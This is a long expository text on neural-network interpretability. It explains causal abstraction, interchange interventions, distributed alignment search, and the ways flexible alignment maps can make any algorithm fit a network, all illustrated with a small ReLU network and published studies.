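Twenty master's students in software engineering looked for the causes of two real errors in an unfamiliar program of 150,000 lines. Ten used the Whyline, and ten used a conventional debugger that had the same interface and let them pause the program and step through it. They had 30 minutes for each error. All ten Whyline users solved the first problem, compared with three debugger users, and they took about half as long. Four Whyline users and no debugger users solved the harder problem. Both groups could examine the program in as much detail as they liked, so the Whyline's advantage came from helping users select what to look at.

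The experiment had limits that probably favored the Whyline. Participants couldn't edit the program, although programmers often find errors by changing code and seeing what happens. People who know a program well may also need less help. Hardly anyone asked "why didn't" questions, which took up to a minute to answer. The tool was also much better at locating faulty code than at showing what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers attribute this to the fact that the tool had no information about what the program was supposed to do, which belongs to Marr's computational level.

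Working backward would help much less with a neural network. Most of what a drawing program does doesn't affect the color of one line, so the Whyline can leave it out. In a typical network, each unit takes input from many or all of the units in the layer before, so a search back from the output soon reaches almost everything. In the small network's run on (3, 5), it would reach all three middle units and both inputs, which is the entire trace. The Java tool's questions and answers also use names that programmers chose, such as "color". Nobody has labeled the units of a trained network, so somebody would have to work out what units such as Y2 stand for before such a tool could give a useful answer.

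## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a simpler account is faithful

Suppose two people propose labels for the units Y1 and Y2 of the small network. One thinks the units register which input is larger, and the other thinks they register how far apart the inputs are. Each then has an account of how the network works:

- Account A: compare the two inputs, then select the larger one.
- Account B: add the sum of the inputs to the absolute difference between them (the gap, whichever is larger), then halve the result.

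Both accounts give the same output as the network for any two positive numbers, so trying more of them can't distinguish the accounts. A trace doesn't distinguish them either. On the input (3, 5), Y1 is 0 and Y2 is 2, which fits both "the second is larger" and "they are 2 apart".

The theory of causal abstraction tests whether a simpler account of a network is faithful. It treats the network and the account as two causal models, one detailed and one simple. The simple model is a faithful simplification if, roughly, corresponding interventions on the two models have corresponding effects.

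### Intervene and translate, or translate and intervene

Medical researchers once thought that total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. They put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total, and their results contradicted each other. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) traces the contradiction to a bad choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. Temperature is a better summary of a gas, because people can work out how heating the gas changes its pressure without following any of the about 10^22 particles in a litre of it.

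To say what makes a summary good, Rubenstein and colleagues define an exact transformation between a detailed causal model L and a simple one H. Each model consists of variables and the rules that fix their values. The definition uses two translations. One, written τ (tau), turns states of L into states of H. The other, written ω (omega), turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The transformation is exact if this equation holds for every permitted intervention i:

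τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here "Run" stands for the values that all the variables end up with. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, carry it out on the simple model and let that run. Both routes must lead to the same place. (The original definition compares probabilities, because most systems that scientists model involve chance. A neural network's forward pass does not, so the version for networks compares single results.)

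Rubenstein and colleagues add two conditions. Every intervention on the simple model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that people could carry it out. If one intervention on the detailed model only adds to another, its translation must also only add to the other's translation. Without this second condition, leaving the detailed model alone could count as intervening on the simple one.

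Whether a simpler model is faithful depends heavily on which interventions are permitted. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The voters belong to three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A simple model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still predict how each advertisement affects the result, but only if interventions are limited to the advertisements. If someone could change the vote of voter 3 alone, that change would have no clear counterpart in a model that contains only totals.

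If too few interventions are permitted, any two causal models can count as exact transformations of each other, even if they have nothing in common. This happens when no interventions are permitted, the circumstances of each model are fixed so that only one outcome is possible, and τ translates every state of one model into the single outcome of the other. Beckers and Halpern conclude that exact transformation is too weak to capture what people mean by abstraction.

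Beckers and Halpern find a similar problem when τ, which translates states, and ω, which translates interventions, can be chosen separately. In one of their examples, one model has two variables, the second of which copies the first, and another model has two independent variables. Suppose the only permitted intervention on the copying model is to set the first variable, and the only one on the independent model is to set both variables to the same value. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other, because ω can match setting the first variable in the copying model with setting both in the independent one. They rule this out by making τ determine ω.

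### Constructive abstraction

The strictest of their definitions is constructive abstraction. Each variable in the simple model has its own group of detailed variables, whose values determine its value. The groups do not overlap, and detailed variables outside them are ignored. The equation must then hold for every intervention on the simple variables. Beckers and Halpern expect this definition to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it a central notion of causal abstraction, "perhaps the paradigmatic" one, and particularly useful for AI models.

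The rule that matches groups of a network's internal values with the variables of a simple model is an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that three operations are enough to build any such map. In the small network, they look like this:

- Dropping variables: remove Y3 and connect the inputs directly to the output, which becomes half of Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2.
- Merging variables: treat Y1 and Y2 as one variable whose value is a pair, such as (0, 2).
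- Merging values: treat several different pairs as the same value.

In Yablo's pigeon example, merging values turns "scarlet" into "red". A simplification most easily goes wrong at this step, because the merged values may have different effects. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing variables with their sum when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes, which is the mistake in using total cholesterol.

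Account B replaces Y1 and Y2 with their sum, so (0, 2) and (2, 0) both become a difference of 2. This is safe because the network's last step adds the two units. Account A records only which unit is above zero, so it merges (2, 0) with (6, 0). Whether this merge is safe depends on what the network does with a 2 and a 6.

### Accounts A and B under an interchange intervention

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, while setting an internal variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. The value therefore comes from a real run of the model. Researchers also call this activation patching.

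The base input is (3, 5) and the source input is (7, 1). We run the network on the base but set Y1 to 6 and Y2 to 0, their values on the source. Y3 keeps its base value of 8, the sum of 3 and 5. The output is half of 6 + 0 + 8, which is 7.

On account B, the same intervention replaces a difference of 2 with a difference of 6. The sum is still 8, so B gives 7, as the network does. On account A, the intervention replaces "the second is larger" with "the first is larger", so A selects the first of the base's two numbers and gives 3, which does not match the network.

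This test alone does not rule out that B was right by luck. Both inputs add up to 8, and the network also outputs 7 on the source, so an account on which Y1 and Y2 simply carry the answer would have predicted 7 too. Tests with other sources do rule out luck.

| Source for Y1 and Y2, with base (3, 5) | Network | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (7, 1) | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| (9, 1) | 8 | 3 | 8 |
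| (5, 3) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| (4, 6) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With (9, 1) as the source, the network outputs 8, a number that appears in neither input. A mechanism that selects one of its inputs could not produce this output. The source (5, 3) provides even stronger evidence against selection. It swaps the values of Y1 and Y2, so they now indicate that the other input is larger, but the output does not change.

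Account A fails the test no matter which of the three middle units are taken to carry out the comparison. There are seven ways to choose one or more of these units. With base (3, 5) and source (7, 1), replacing the chosen units' values with those from the source gives 4, 5, 7 or 8, depending on the choice, but A requires 3.

This result conflicts with a published example. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use this same network to illustrate their three operations, and they present account A as an abstraction of it. They drop Y3, merge Y1 and Y2, and then merge the values of the pair into 1 or 0 according to whether Y1 is at least zero. That condition is always true, because ReLU never gives a negative number. Changing it to "above zero" gives the comparison they intended, but the interchange intervention still fails, because (2, 0) and (6, 0) both become 1 and have different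 effects on the output. A is therefore not a constructive abstraction of the network by their own definition. The paper also notes that building a simple model with an alignment map does not guarantee an abstraction, and gives a tiny example in which merging two values destroys a dependence, as it does in account A.

The corrected version of A does pass every test if people may intervene only on the inputs. On every ordinary run with positive inputs, Y1 is above zero exactly when the first input is larger, so anyone could read the comparison off the activations without error. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring too much from this kind of success. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a clever enough device might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond uses the word for anything. Similarly, the small network's activations carry information about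 which input is larger, but its output does not depend on that information.

The difference between the accounts also matters in practice. Account A doesn't explain how a mechanism for selecting inputs could output 1 on (−3, −5), but someone who believes account B can check whether the network computed the sum or the difference incorrectly.

### Measuring partial faithfulness

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) brought this theory to neural networks, and since then researchers have mostly tested for causal abstraction by running many interchange interventions. They seldom find that a simple model perfectly matches a network that does something complicated, so they report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output.

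We can calculate this number exactly for the small network. With whole-number prices from 1 to 10, there are 100 possible inputs and 10,000 pairs of base and source. If we replace Y1 and Y2 together, account B matches the network in all 10,000 cases. Account A matches in only 670 (6.7%), although its accuracy on runs without interventions is 100%. In those 670 cases, the base and source have the same gap in the same direction, so the intervention leaves Y1 and Y2 unchanged.

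The score depends on which interventions the test includes. If the source is always the same as the base, interchange intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy, and A scores 100% again. The score also depends on the number of possible outputs. When a network answers only yes or no, even a worthless account will match it about half the time.

Interchange intervention accuracy is one way to measure approximate abstraction. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* leaves open how to measure the distance between two results, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the distances into one number. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds whole numbers and a simpler one that handles only multiples of 10. If the simpler model rounds both numbers down before adding, its answer is 10 too low whenever the last digits sum to 10 or more. This happens for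 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

An average error can be small even when a rare error is large. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest distance instead, which seems better for someone worried about the worst case. The paper also proves that, for constructive alignment maps, if a simple model is approximately right about a system, one can construct a similar detailed model about which it is exactly right. An account that is slightly wrong about the real network therefore exactly describes a similar one.

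Interchange interventions only copy values that occur on some input, so a perfect score on every variable does not cover states that no input produces. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) slightly overstates the result when it takes such a score to show that all possible interventions have the same effect in the two models. For a language model, nobody can try more than a tiny sample of the base and source inputs.

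Researchers can also use the test to train a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a training method that rewards a network both for giving the right outputs and for matching a chosen simple model under interchange interventions. The method is based on the idea that having a certain causal structure just means behaving in certain ways under intervention.

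### When the variables are not in the units

The tests so far assume that each variable of the simple model has its own units. But in a trained network, one unit can contribute to several variables at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem with a network small enough to check by hand.

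The network computes "and" on two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), so it should answer "true" only if both are 1. The inputs are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. The network turns the sheet by 20 degrees, and two hidden units, H1 and H2, record the point's new coordinates. The network answers "true" if H1 + H2 is above 1.8.

| Input | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
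| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The network is right on all four inputs, but an intervention rules out the natural guess that H1 stores the first input and H2 stores the second. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace H1 in the base with its value from the source. If the guess were right, the network would now have "true" for both inputs and output "true". Instead, H1 + H2 becomes 0.60 + 0.94, or 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

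The test fails only because the network stores each input across two units. If we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees before making the exchange, one new coordinate equals the first input and the other equals the second. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating the result forward again gives the hidden state for (1, 1), and the network outputs "true". With this change, every such test succeeds.

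In a larger network nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduce, finds it by trial and error:

1. Choose a simple model and a layer of the network.
2. Rotate the layer's activations on the base and on the source in the same way. Each new coordinate is a weighted mixture of units.
3. Copy some of the new coordinates from the source to the base.
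4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the output with the simple model's output, and adjust the rotation to make mismatches rarer.

The adjustment uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, but the network's own weights stay fixed. Only the rotation changes.

No rotation makes account A faithful. The small network's output is half the sum of its middle units, so copying a rotated coordinate either leaves the output unchanged or changes it by an amount that depends on the numbers in the source. But A requires the output to be 3 for *every* source whose first number is larger.

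### The hierarchical equality network

The best-known success of the method concerns a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. A person or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, which can be either "same" or "different". The right answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is "false" for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair matches. An obvious algorithm is to check whether each pair matches and then whether the two results agree. Some researchers had argued that such tasks require a system that manipulates symbols, which would rule out ordinary neural networks.

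A network that follows this algorithm is easy to build. In a simplified version by Geiger and colleagues, each object is 0 or 1, and two hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), which are the rules for Y1 and Y2. Both units are 0 when the objects match, and one of them is 1 when they don't, so together the units represent whether the objects are the same. For a hand-built network with three possible shapes, the researchers could check every case: 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network and the algorithm agreed in all of them.

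A network that learns the task from examples is harder to interpret. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network that answered perfectly, even for objects absent from its training data. Its weights gave no indication of whether it used the algorithm. The researchers then tested three accounts of the network's intermediate computations, and compared rotated coordinates with groups of ordinary units.

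| Account of the intermediate step | Best score after rotation | Best score from a search through groups of units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the two pairs matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. So the algorithm was in the network, in its first layer, but was nearly invisible to anyone who looked at units one group at a time. (The researchers also tried the ordinary units closest to the rotated coordinates they had found. That raised the score for the two-pair account only to 0.73.)

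These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same examples that the search used to find the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. The low score for "which object comes first" is reassuring, since it shows that the search cannot make every account fit. The researchers also ran the search on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It found nothing in small networks, but scores began to rise once the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input, because there was so much random structure to search through.

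Geiger, Wu and colleagues then asked whether the network had compared the two objects or had only stored them side by side. They looked for the identity of the first object within the coordinates for the left pair and scored 0.51, which indicates that the coordinates encoded whether the objects matched, but not the objects themselves.

The same check had the opposite result in BERT, an older language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi", because every taxi is a car, but adding "not" reverses the direction. The researchers got a perfect score for an account with two intermediate variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether the first word implies the second. But they could separate the coordinates for the second variable almost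 perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of 0.98, so at that point in the network the coordinates represented just the two words. The account had passed because replacing both words also replaces the relation between them.

BERT's perfect score was genuine, and the simple model did predict the effects of the interventions. But the simple model's label for the variable suggested that BERT had already done some reasoning that it may not have done until later. A high score confirms a variable's causal role but doesn't establish how the network represents it.

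The original method requires people to decide in advance how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step by learning the number during the search, which makes the method practical for Alpaca, a much larger model. In all these studies, the researchers rotate the space of activations but do not bend it. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some suitable translation of this kind. Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm then depends heavily on which translations are considered suitable, particularly if people allow non-linear alignment maps.

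### Faithful at every level

Causal abstraction turns a proposed explanation into many predictions, each of which an experiment can refute. A trace cannot provide such a test, because every trace of the small network on positive inputs fits accounts A and B equally well. Causal abstraction also addresses Thompson's worry that people may accept a false story about a network because it is satisfying. Account A is arguably more satisfying than B, because it is how most people would do the task and how most programmers would write it.

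Someone still has to think of an account before it can be tested. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this approach "what-then-where", meaning that researchers first guess an algorithm and then search the network for it. Failed tests of account A would not have produced account B if nobody had thought of adding the sum to the difference.

Nor does the theory choose among accounts that pass. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that every causal model is an exact transformation of itself, which they regard as a sanity check on their definition. It means that a network is a perfectly faithful account of itself, and that faithfulness alone gives nobody a reason to prefer anything shorter than the full set of weights and rules. They also prove that an exact transformation of an exact transformation is exact, so one faithful account can lead to many. For positive inputs, the small network has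 at least these:

| Account | What lies between input and output |
|---|---|
| The network itself | Y1, Y2 and Y3 |
| Add the sum and the difference, then halve | The sum and the difference |
| Find twice the larger number, then halve it | One number |
| Output the larger number | Nothing |

All four accounts pass every test that applies to them. Fewer tests apply to the shorter accounts because they have fewer variables to intervene on, and only tests on the inputs apply to "output the larger number." The same pattern appears in the trained equality network, where "whether the left pair matches" scored 0.99 and the fuller account scored 1.00. These two accounts don't really conflict, since the first is the fuller account with one variable dropped.

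Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. They suggest that people might sometimes prefer a slightly inaccurate model with few variables to an accurate but complicated one. Geiger and colleagues give a reason for this besides convenience. A network might follow the equality algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would describe the network perfectly faithfully. But under that description the network makes no mistake about the pair, because treating the two objects as the same is part of the algorithm. To say that the network *misjudges* the pair, we have to describe it with the simpler algorithm, which fits less well.

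The same choice arises with the small network's output of 1 on (−3, −5). An exact account includes the ReLU around the sum, so 1 is the correct result under that account. The output is an error only if we describe the network as picking the larger number.

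## Abstractions that can be fitted to any system

According to Account A, the small network compares its two inputs and selects the larger. This account failed the interchange tests under every rotation of the activations, but it passes them all with a more flexible alignment map. Philosophers have worried about this kind of success since at least the 1980s.

### A rock that runs every program

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

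A program that only switches between two states, A and B, once a minute goes through ABABABA in seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because changing light and gravity from outside keep altering it. We can call its states during the first minute s1, those during the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. If we define "state a" as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "state b" as being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through abababa, so under this mapping it has run the program. The same method works for any other program that takes no input, and Putnam extended it to programs that take input. John Searle argued similarly that a wall runs any program one likes. Both wanted to show that having a mind cannot consist in running the right program, since rocks and walls would then have minds.

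Chalmers replies that a program also specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arise. If something had disturbed the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that was neither a nor b. And if the program has states C and D that this run never reached, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has matched only "a particular trace" of the program, the states it goes through on one run.

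But Chalmers finds this reply insufficient. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably passes through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the program states in the run. Other dial positions can stand for runs that start from the remaining program states. Every claim about what the program would do is then also true of the rock. Chalmers therefore wants programs with more structure. As Geiger and colleagues describe his solution, the program's state has several components, each matched to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must match those between the components.

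Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends only the weaker claim that any open physical system implements the trace of a program's run over a limited time. This claim poses little problem for explaining a neural network, but it is a reason not to infer much from a match with one trace.

### Why any algorithm can fit any network

Causal abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's demands, because it tests what would happen under interventions and gives each variable its own part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is still too weak if people may use any reversible alignment map they like. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

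- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
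- The network gives the right output for every input.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) almost certainly loses no information when its weights are random. The small network loses no information for positive inputs, but this is not true for all inputs, because (−3, −13) and (−4, −14) both produce the activations 10, 0 and 0.

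The small network also shows why the theorem holds. For positive inputs, we can translate its three activations into three new values: whether the first input is larger, the first input, and the second input. This loses no information, because the activations determine the inputs. We repeat the test that account A failed, with base (3, 5) and source (7, 1), and copy only the first new value. The result is "first is larger, 3, 5". No input produces this combination, so we can translate it back into any activations not already assigned to another combination. Account A requires an output of 3, so we choose activations that add up to 6.

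| New values | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Second is larger, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 8 | 5 |
| First is larger, 7, 1 | 6, 0, 8 | 7 |
| First is larger, 3, 5 (never occurs on an ordinary run) | 1, 1, 4 | 3 |

We can treat every other mismatched combination the same way, and we never run out of activations because infinitely many sets of three numbers add up to any given total. Account A now scores 100% on the same 10,000 pairs of prices, up from 6.7%.

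The general proof goes through the network layer by layer. Sutter and colleagues use a map in which every single coordinate takes a different value for every input, so any variable of the algorithm can be read off any coordinate. An intervention mixes coordinates from different inputs. The map translates each mixture into unused activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. (The theorem covers only interchange interventions.)

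The small network still halves a sum. The selection happens in the map, since whoever fills in the last row of the table has to work out account A's answer first. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments, because it holds even when the map has to get the effects of interventions right.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues searched for three kinds of map: ordinary groups of units, rotations, and reversible neural networks of various sizes.

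The first test was the hierarchical equality task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With rotations, the expected algorithm was much easier to find in the first layer than in the third, as in the original study. With neural maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The earlier conclusion about where the network makes its comparisons therefore depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

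The exception was "which object comes first", which scored about 50% with every kind of map, although a suitable map should exist. Further experiments suggested that the neural maps tried were too small. A low score therefore does not by itself show that an account is false, because the search for a map may have been too limited.

The other task was to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With neural maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialized models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which cannot do the task, though less well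 than it fitted their random versions.

A model that fails the task can pass the test because the test runs the model with altered activations, and a complex map can, in effect, learn the task and put the right answer into those activations.

The 410-million-weight model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer neural map fitted the algorithm to the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

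### Many accounts of one small network

Even without such complicated maps, several accounts can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. In one experiment, the network had to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first or only the second is true.

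The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each and tried to fit two candidate algorithms to it. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways between them. The researchers also started from the network and searched for parts that could do the whole task with everything else removed. They found 85, and the units of each part could be interpreted as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways on average.

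As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect fits between algorithms and networks rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect fit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of fits, but the reduction leveled off after four tasks.

Finding one algorithm in two places need not be a contradiction, because a network can store the same value twice. But it means that a perfect score can't determine where the value is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that exact transformations do not determine where the network represents each variable. Finding two algorithms is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to say that the network uses one rather than the other.

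### Directions that a network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a simple rotation can also mislead. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and its output is 2 × H2 + H3. H1 does not affect the output. H2 would, but it is always zero, so only H3 carries the input to the output.

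Suppose a researcher rotates the coordinates so that one of them mixes H1 and H2 equally, then copies that coordinate's value from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The activations change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. The coordinate appears to carry the input only because the intervention used the difference in H1 between the runs, which affects nothing, to switch on H2, which is never on in an ordinary run.

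Makelov and colleagues found what they believe is the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They measured how much an intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that no preference remained on average. Copying a single direction in one block of units reduced the preference by 47%, but copying all the activations in that block slightly increased it. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell from 47% to 13.5%. Copying a direction elsewhere in the model, where they expected to find the signal, reduced the preference by 141%, and by 128% after the same removal.

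Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this removal test also rejects good explanations. Everyone agrees that H3 carries the signal in the copying network, but if we remove the part of the H3 direction that cannot affect the output and copy the rest from 5 into 1, the output is only 1.8. Wu and colleagues also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to this signal, so one part could matter without changing the answer alone.

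Wu and colleagues seem right about the removal test. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, where different coordinates turn the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. The result for the whole block is harder to dismiss. If the block normally passed on the order of the names, copying everything in it should have weakened the model's preference. Two signals in the block might cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because very many blocks would need similar pairs.

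### Allowing only linear maps

One remedy is to ban complicated maps, for example by allowing only linear ones. Linear maps, which include rotations, can only form weighted sums of activations, so they exclude the table that made account A fit. The Pythia results also suggest that linear maps detect something a model acquires in training.

But nobody has shown that networks must store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction stored a symbol and its size stored the symbol's position. No linear map can separate the symbol from its position. They add that nobody has yet found a causal variable in a trained large language model that needs a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues think it is reasonable to allow only linear maps if there is independent evidence that the variable is stored linearly.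 A researcher who assumes linear storage to get a result can't then use that result as evidence for linear storage.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ban would not be enough. Its thought experiment adds one neuron to an English language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then pushes the model from "is" toward "are". The test would therefore support an account in which English verbs become plural after "the woman".

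Real models often already have directions that distinguish inputs without affecting the behavior in question, so no such neuron has to be added. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found spurious variables of this kind in trained models, on a grammar task and on two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The model normally uses the direction that changes the verb in the grammar task, unlike H2 in the copying network, so searching for normally inactive directions would not reveal the mistake.

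### Charging for complexity

Another remedy is to allow any map but count its complexity against the account, because a short account with a complicated map has only moved the complexity into the map. This works well for the small network, where the map for account B needs only the sum of Y1 and Y2, while the map for account A needs instructions for every mismatched combination. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the map needed for a near-perfect fit became simpler as training went on, so the map's complexity seems to reflect something about the model.

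It is much harder to decide how much to penalize a map for its complexity. A researcher might have to choose between a rotation that scores 90% and an eight-layer neural map that scores 100%. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to make this choice. Researchers had the same trouble with probes, small models trained to read a variable off a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed solutions included measuring the probe's description length, but the debate was never resolved.

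Penalizing complex maps also does little when the rival maps are about equally simple, as in the XOR experiments. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* questions whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit, and reports that simplicity could not single out one explanation in its experiments.

### Predicting behavior on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map fits. Such a map gives people real control over the network. For example, anyone with account A's table can make the small network output whichever of its two inputs they choose. Woodward's view of explanation, which concerns control and what-if questions, seems to give no grounds for objecting.

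They argue that not every such algorithm explains much. A good explanation should also help people predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child does the equality task correctly with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down. If she can't, she was not using the algorithm in its general form.

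This standard catches at least some of the spurious fits. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Their maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how new the inputs are. Geiger and colleagues also cite a more encouraging study, in which finding causal variables with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variations of a task. For example, the task might be to tell whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variation might give the price in Turkish lira.

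However, testing new inputs alone would not reveal the flaw in account A, because its map can follow a general rule instead of listing cases. For example, whenever the comparison doesn't fit the inputs, the map can use activations that add up to twice the smaller number. With a rule like this, account A passes the interchange tests even on new prices.

Changing the network does expose it. Reversing the signs of Y1 and Y2 in the last step makes the network output the smaller of two positive numbers, which account B implies and account A gives no reason to expect. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to hold up under further training, and they expect little help from maps that have little to do with how the system works. They suspect that the right restrictions on maps will differ between brains and artificial networks, and between sets of tasks.

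## Compression, and behavior that resists it

We cannot use interventions to choose among the faithful accounts of the small network, which range from its full set of rules to "output the larger number". Most people would choose the shortest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, go further and treat compression as part of explanation itself. On their view, a good explanation uses the regularities in a set of observations to describe those observations more briefly.

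To compare lengths, we need a unit. The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to state it in a fixed code. An account full of mistakes could be very short, so researchers often use a two-part code, which adds the cost of fixing the mistakes:

total length = bits for the account + bits to correct its errors

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum description length principle to neural networks by adding two terms, how complex an explanation is and how much it gets wrong about the model. Under the principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues prefer to decide in advance how much error is tolerable and then look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

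### A rule with exceptions against a table

We can try the two-part code on the small network, using eight bits for each character of English. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from −1 to 10, which gives 144 pairs. The network produces 12 different output values, so a table needs 4 bits per pair, or 576 bits in total.

The rule "output the larger number" has 24 characters and takes 192 bits to write. It is wrong for three pairs: (−1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each correction takes 8 bits to identify the pair and 4 bits to give the right output, so all three take 36 bits. A longer rule, "output the larger number, or half the gap if the sum is negative", is never wrong and takes 512 bits.

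| Account | Inputs from −1 to 10 | Inputs from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all outputs | 576 bits | 2,205 bits |
| Short rule plus exceptions | 228 bits | 3,132 bits |
| Longer rule | 512 bits | 512 bits |

On the first range, the short rule plus its three exceptions is the shortest description. On the second, the short rule is wrong for 210 of the 441 pairs, and listing the corrections takes more space than writing out the whole table. Putting the exception into the rule then gives a shorter description.

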